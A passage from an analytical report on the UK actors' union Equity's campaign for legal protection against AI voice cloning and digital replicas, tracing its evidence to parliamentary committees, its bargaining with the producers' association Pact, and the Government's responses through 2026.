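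Fleming put union membership at 70% or 80% in the traditional performing arts. He said Netflix and Apple had signed agreements because they were used to unions, and he wanted the law to push games companies to do the same. He told the peers that Equity should be able to point to a "statutory obligation" to pay performers something, and then negotiate the terms. This can be reconciled with his opposition to statutory royalties if Parliament creates the duty to pay and leaves the amount to bargaining.

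Whether games companies would then negotiate with the union depends on the kind of right. If a studio can have each actor sign the right away on the day of the recording, it has no need to negotiate with the union. Budd's unwaivable rights or Pavis's ban on transfers would make the legal minimum that Fleming wanted much stronger.

Bell asked Fleming about another of Vallance's recommendations, that the creative and AI industries should agree a code of conduct and the Government should legislate only if they failed. Fleming thought this brought the wrong people together. He said Equity needed agreements with the companies that hire performers and use AI, not with the people who develop it.

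In December 2024, Lynes argued for patience. He said that film distributors were already avoiding tools with doubtful training data because they did not know how the courts would rule, and that unions were strong enough to govern how companies behaved. He thought it would be dangerous to "jump in too quickly" to something moving so fast. Field disagreed, saying that industry bodies had spent 18 months to two years agreeing on their principles and now wanted legislation to back them up.

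On the second panel, Natasha Irons asked what was wrong with leaving it to the industry. Budd conceded that film and television could largely resolve the issues through collective bargaining, but said that much of the entertainment industry had no such framework and that practices there were often more exploitative. He wanted the committee to hold a similar inquiry into video games. Newton-Rex added that where the law is unclear, as in America, investors tell AI companies not to waste time on licences. Lynes's argument therefore holds up fairly well for film, but is weak for people who record adverts at home.

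### The negotiations with Pact

Equity's talks with Pact, the producers' association, tested what bargaining could achieve where the union was strongest. Budd told the Culture, Media and Sport Committee that the two sides had been negotiating over AI for six months and both accepted the principles of consent and compensation. He hoped to have new terms in early 2025.

Equity and Pact still had no deal a year later, in December 2025, when Equity asked its film and television members whether they would refuse to let producers scan them on set. Rumney (2025), in *Equity Conducting Indicative Ballot of Members Over AI*, told Pact's members that the negotiations had been constructive overall. A Pact spokesperson said in Televisual's *Equity to ballot members on AI protections* that digital replicas and altered performances were "not in dispute at all", because the two sides had agreed how producers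 would obtain consent and pay where payment was due. They disagreed about AI training. Screen Daily reported that Equity wanted to bar producers, content owners and third parties from using performers' data to train AI without informed consent, and thought Pact's assurances inadequate.

IBC reported that 99.6% of voting members backed refusing scans, on a turnout of about 75%. The ballot was indicative, so members would have needed a second, statutory vote before they could legally take industrial action. Refusing a scan also makes it harder to build a replica of an actor, but it doesn't stop a company from training on films she has already made.

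Pact then made an improved offer, which according to Morning Star included new wording on AI, and the talks continued. In June 2026 The Canary (2026) reported that the agreement still contained no AI protections, and that Equity wanted the terms SAG-AFTRA had won from the American studios. Equity reached a separate deal that month for programmes made for the Welsh-language broadcaster S4C. It requires producers to get informed consent before digitally recreating or reusing a performance.

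Equity put a three-year offer from Pact to almost 8,000 members on 16 November 2026 and recommended that they accept. In *Equity secures AI protections for performers*, Creamer (2026) quoted Fleming as calling the offer's AI provisions "the best" in the business. Members were also voting on higher minimum fees, which the offer raised by 24% for the biggest films and 9% for television.

EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026) summarises a Guardian report on the AI terms. Producers would need a performer's permission for each project in which they used a digital replica, and would have to pay for its use. They could not use replicas during a strike where the performer's consent is required. But Equity told members that the offer included no explicit protections against AI training.

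Bargaining had therefore produced, without a new law, much of what Fleming described in the Cushing case. But it took nearly two years longer than Budd had hoped and did not secure the consent to training that Equity had sought, even in an industry where most performers belong to the union. This supports Equity's view that it needed Parliament's help, and suggests it needed that help in film and television as well as in games.

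The ballot closed on 30 November 2026. If members accepted the offer, the agreement will run from January 2027 to the end of 2029, and until it ends film and television actors will have to rely on the law or their individual contracts for any control over AI training.

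## How did committees and the Government respond to Equity's evidence?

### Early support for the Beijing Treaty

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *At risk: our creative future* in January 2023, three months after it questioned Fleming. The committee asked the Government to ratify the Beijing Treaty "at the earliest opportunity" and to pause its plan for a broad text and data mining exception, both of which Fleming had argued for.

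When the Lords debated the report on 7 July 2023, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones said that the Alliance for Intellectual Property and the committee had been instrumental in persuading the minister, George Freeman, not to go ahead with the exception. He mentioned Equity only when he turned to performers, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Creative Industries (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2023). He described its "major campaign", which he called Stop Stealing the Show, and said that others were using AI to reproduce performers' voices and likenesses without consent. He recognised that the Beijing Treaty would not deal with this, and asked what the Government would do.

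The Government's reply to the committee was favourable to the treaty, but ministers said they would first have to consult on its optional provisions. Clement-Jones thought this sounded "a bit qualified". Ministers had promised the consultation for that spring, but it did not open until September.

The Commons science committee, which also heard from Fleming in this period, published an interim report on AI governance in August 2023 and a final one in May 2024. The interim report listed twelve challenges for policymakers, including copyright and the use of AI to misrepresent people. In the final report, the MPs called it "inevitable" that AI developers would agree a financial settlement for past infringements. This view was closer to Njoku-Goodwin's evidence than to Fleming's, because any settlement over a film would usually go to its producer.

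The Lords report on large language models, published in February 2024, did not draw directly on evidence from Equity, which had not submitted any. The peers cited BECS once, in a footnote listing about 17 bodies that had commented on unlicensed training.

The Commons culture committee had taken up the performers' case in its August 2023 report on creative technology, 15 months before Budd gave evidence to the committee. The MPs asked the Government to protect performers from misuse of their likeness by generative AI and, "at minimum", to bring forward ratification of the treaty by the time it replied to the report.

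Ministers largely agreed. In their reply, which the House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee published in January 2024, they committed to ratifying the treaty and said they expected it to come into force in the second half of that year. They had already consulted on draft legislation. They also accepted that neither the treaty nor existing performers' rights dealt properly with deepfakes, and said the Intellectual Property Office would explore the case for stronger protections.

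On AI training, the same reply relied on a code of practice that AI companies, performers and rights holders were negotiating. They never agreed on a code. Fleming had told MPs in 2023 that such talks involved the wrong people.

### What the MPs took from Equity in April 2025

Equity sent both Budd and a written submission (BF20019) to the film and television inquiry. Broadcast's *Calls for more regional support also fed into CMS committee* contrasted the union's call for stronger legal protection with Pact's worry that Parliament might rush legislation.

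The Culture, Media and Sport Committee used Equity's evidence heavily in the AI chapter of its report. Twelve footnotes in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence* cite Budd, Equity's submission or the union's published survey. The committee quoted Equity's warning that an opt-out would "throw open centuries of creative content to exploitation", and relied on Budd's evidence that data protection law was failing performers because nobody enforced it properly.

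They were less careful with the survey, presenting its 65% and 79% findings as true of performers in general without mentioning how few people had answered.

The table sets Equity's requests beside the committee's recommendations and the evidence it cited on each point.

| Equity's request | Recommendation in April 2025 | Evidence the committee cited |
|---|---|---|
| No opt-out exception for AI training | Abandon it and require developers to license works | Equity, Newton-Rex, Pavis and others |
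| Stop companies reading old contracts as consent to AI | Legislate to stop this | Pavis, the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and a newspaper report |
| Ratify the Beijing Treaty, with unwaivable moral rights | Do both within six months | Budd, Equity, Pavis and the committee's own 2023 report |
| Amend the 1988 Act to cover performance synthetisation | Review the Act within six months | Equity and Pavis |
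| Enforce data protection law and clarify how it fits with intellectual property | Include data protection law in the same review | Budd and Pavis |
| An image right, with a register like Guernsey's | None | Equity, Pavis and the TUC on the gap in the law; nothing on Guernsey |
| An inquiry into video games | None | Pavis on the risk from games |

The MPs' recommendation on historical contracts most closely matches something Budd said, but they did not cite him for it. They cited Pavis, who wanted performers to transfer rights only for a particular project, and the TUC, which wanted proof of a worker's "free and informed consent". The recommendation did not cover new contracts.

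Pavis also shares credit with Budd for the MPs' statement that a "patchwork" of outdated laws had left performers vulnerable. The footnote cites both of them, although it was Pavis who used the word at the hearing. However, the committee's conclusion that film and television had a history of collective bargaining that other creative industries lacked closely follows Budd's answer to Natasha Irons. The committee does not name him there, but it does not name witnesses in any of the chapter's conclusions.

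In their treaty recommendation, the MPs slightly confused waiving a right with transferring it. They explained an unwaivable right as one that a performer cannot transfer, and quoted Pavis's warning that media companies would otherwise acquire it, but she was talking about a new image right. Performers already cannot transfer their moral rights under the 1988 Act, but they can waive them, which means agreeing not to enforce them. Budd wanted to prevent this, and the MPs did recommend unwaivable rights.

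### From a proposed amendment to a review

Equity's submission also set out the amendment that Fleming had called straightforward. Section 182 of the 1988 Act requires a performer's consent to record a live performance, and section 182A requires consent to copy a recording. Equity proposed that cloning a live performance should count as recording it, that cloning from a recording should count as copying it, and that both sections should mention performance synthetisation. As an alternative, it suggested a separate right to control the reproduction of performances.

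Which section applies matters because a performer can assign the right in section 182A but not the one in section 182. The narrator in the earlier example has assigned her section 182A right, which covers copying, to her publisher. If Parliament treated a clone made from her audiobook purely as a copy, the publisher might own the claim against the company that cloned her voice. If the clone counted as a new recording, she would keep the claim, although a publisher could still ask for her consent in the contract.

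The MPs listed these proposals in full but did not endorse them. They asked the Government to review whether it needed further legislation "to prevent unlicensed use of data for AI purposes". That wording misses part of Equity's problem, because a company could buy a licence for the audiobook from the narrator's publisher and still clone her voice.

It is odder that the committee left out an image right. It quoted Equity on the "urgent need" for one and concluded that the law was failing to protect performers from voice cloning and deepfakes, but recommended no right against either. It also did not discuss the Guernsey register, which Equity had been asking for since its 2022 report. The MPs could have taken up Budd's suggestion about video games later without putting it in a report to ministers, because a committee chooses its own inquiries.

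### The Government's reply in July 2025

The Culture, Media and Sport Committee published the Government's reply on 3 July 2025 as its *4th Special Report* (2025). On AI training, ministers said they were considering 11,500 responses to their consultation and "keeping an open mind about what the answer might be", as Screen Daily reported. They expected transparency measures to be an important part of any legislation.

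The Government was less supportive of the committee's proposal for an ethical AI certification scheme, which the MPs wanted to make compulsory for productions claiming tax incentives. It feared that the scheme would restrict innovation and make the incentives less attractive. Equity had not made certification one of its main demands, but compulsory rules on consent could have given performers some protection while they waited for new rights.

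Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the committee, told the Commons that day that the Government had "rejected or ignored a raft of proposals" to protect artists' intellectual property and moral rights. She said the creative industries minister might be called "the Government's very own Dr No", according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 3rd July 2025* (2025). The six months her committee had allowed for ratifying the treaty and reviewing the law ended in October.

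### Why the peers did not want to reform copyright

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published the next major report on 6 March 2026. Equity had given no evidence to the inquiry, but some of its work reached the committee through the joint report *Brave New World?*, which the committee cited several times and credited to the Independent Society of Musicians. One quoted passage warned that companies could capture a performer's voice or face once and reuse it indefinitely without further consent or payment.

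The Government had said in its consultation that "the status quo cannot continue". The peers replied, in effect, that copyright law was sound and that AI companies were not following it. Training usually involves making digital copies of works, so in their view developers need permission unless an exception applies. They did not accept that training should be exempt from copyright rules because developers call it learning.

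The peers also argued from the companies' lobbying that developers would not need a new exception if they were confident that existing ones covered their training. This is suggestive, but a company might ask for a clear exception simply to avoid years of litigation that it expected to win.

The peers thought the main problem was enforcement. Copyright owners could not find out which works a developer had copied, much of the training took place abroad, and going to court was expensive. The peers also were not persuaded that a weaker law would bring much investment. They compared the £12 billion that the AI sector contributed to the economy in 2024 with the £124 billion from the creative industries in 2023. These totals show what Britain might put at risk, but not how much either industry would gain or lose from a change in the law.

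This can be reconciled with Equity's call to amend the 1988 Act, because the Act deals with copyright and performers' rights in separate parts. The peers opposed changes that would reduce the incentive to license copyright works. They thought legislation might be necessary only for imitation. Guadamuz, who had sat beside Fleming in 2022, told them that performers have no right of adaptation, which leaves them exposed to voice cloning.

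The committee recommended protecting creators and performers against unauthorised digital replicas and giving them "clear, enforceable control" over the commercial use of their identity. Fleming had asked the same committee for an image right in 2022. This time it relied on evidence from BECS, the musicians' society and several academics. Even Google told it that unauthorised replicas were among the most pressing concerns about AI and intellectual property.

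The peers did not decide which law should contain the new right. The photographers' representative, Isabelle Doran, suggested keeping it outside copyright law. Alina Trapova of University College London wanted separate legislation on deepfakes and did not think it should create another source of income. BECS wanted performers to be able to license their replicas but not assign the right, which would avoid the problem with Guernsey's transferable image rights. The committee did not adopt Equity's amendments to performers' rights, though they remained possible.

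Unlike Equity's amendments, the recommendation also covered AI outputs "in the style of" an artist. The peers had just quoted Guadamuz's warning that protecting style through copyright could create monopolies over artistic techniques. A separate right would face much the same problem. The peers asked the Government to safeguard freedom of expression, and noted that a Danish bill on digital imitations makes an exception for satire and parody.

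### Transparency and payment

The peers wanted the Government to publicly rule out an opt-out exception, as Australia's government had done in October 2025. This was Equity's position, but nearly every creative body that gave evidence shared it. The peers also wanted large AI developers to have a legal duty to disclose what they train on, with a regulator to enforce it. Neither Fleming nor Budd had asked for such a duty.

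The committee suggested that the Government explore an unwaivable right to equitable remuneration when AI systems use works or performances, with collecting societies handling the money. This differs from the approach of Fleming, who preferred bargaining to statutory royalties, and is closer to the work of BECS. It might also suit the narrator better than bargaining, since she could be paid even after assigning her rights to the publisher.

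The committee made no new recommendation on the Beijing Treaty. It noted that BECS wanted ratification and said in a footnote that the committee itself had recommended this three years earlier.

### The Government's position since March 2026

The Government published its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* on 18 March 2026, as the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required. In it, ministers dropped their preference for an opt-out. They did not choose a replacement, as SCL's *UK government issues report on AI and copyright* explained. The Government intended to watch the market, court cases and foreign legislation before acting. BECS welcomed the decision to drop the preference but criticised this "wait and see" approach.

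Ministers were more definite about digital replicas. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, they accepted that copyright and performers' rights gave inadequate protection against AI imitations, and they were willing to explore a new personality right. They also acknowledged that passing off and registered trade marks might protect well-known artists, much as Hayleigh Bosher had told MPs in 2023.

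In their reply to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, ministers mostly repeated these positions and promised a summer consultation on replicas. They also planned a taskforce on labelling AI content, a review of tools for creators to control their works online, and a working group on licensing for smaller creative organisations. Baroness Keeley, the committee's chair, welcomed the Government's change of mind on the opt-out but said best practice on transparency would not be enough without a mandatory framework.

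The Government has retreated on the treaty. In January 2024 ministers expected it to be in force within the year. By May 2025, after the change of government, ministers were "considering options" for ratifying it. Baroness Twycross gave the same answer on 9 April 2026, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Performing Arts* (2026). She added that the Government would take the time to get it right, "in line with British interests and values", but gave no date.

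The replica consultation could only gather views on a law that Parliament would still need to pass. In June 2026 Clifford Chance's *Minding your personal business* (2026) confirmed that the UK still had no standalone right in personal identity. When the Culture Secretary, Lisa Nandy, later pledged to tackle abusive and non-consensual images, Equity (2026) called on her to introduce personality rights.

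The union followed this with an open letter to Nandy on 30 November. The signatories included Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet, Olivia Colman and Stephen Fry, whose synthetic reading of *The Hobbit* Fleming had mentioned to MPs three years before. More than 6,000 people signed, according to *Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and More Urge UK Government* (Bryant, 2026). The signatories wanted performers, politicians and the public to have the right to object to unauthorised AI replicas of their appearance, voice, mannerisms and movement.

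Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026) quotes the signatories as writing, "Currently, there are no protections in place." This was an exaggeration, since a star such as McKellen might win a passing off claim. But the personality right that could help less famous performers had not become law.
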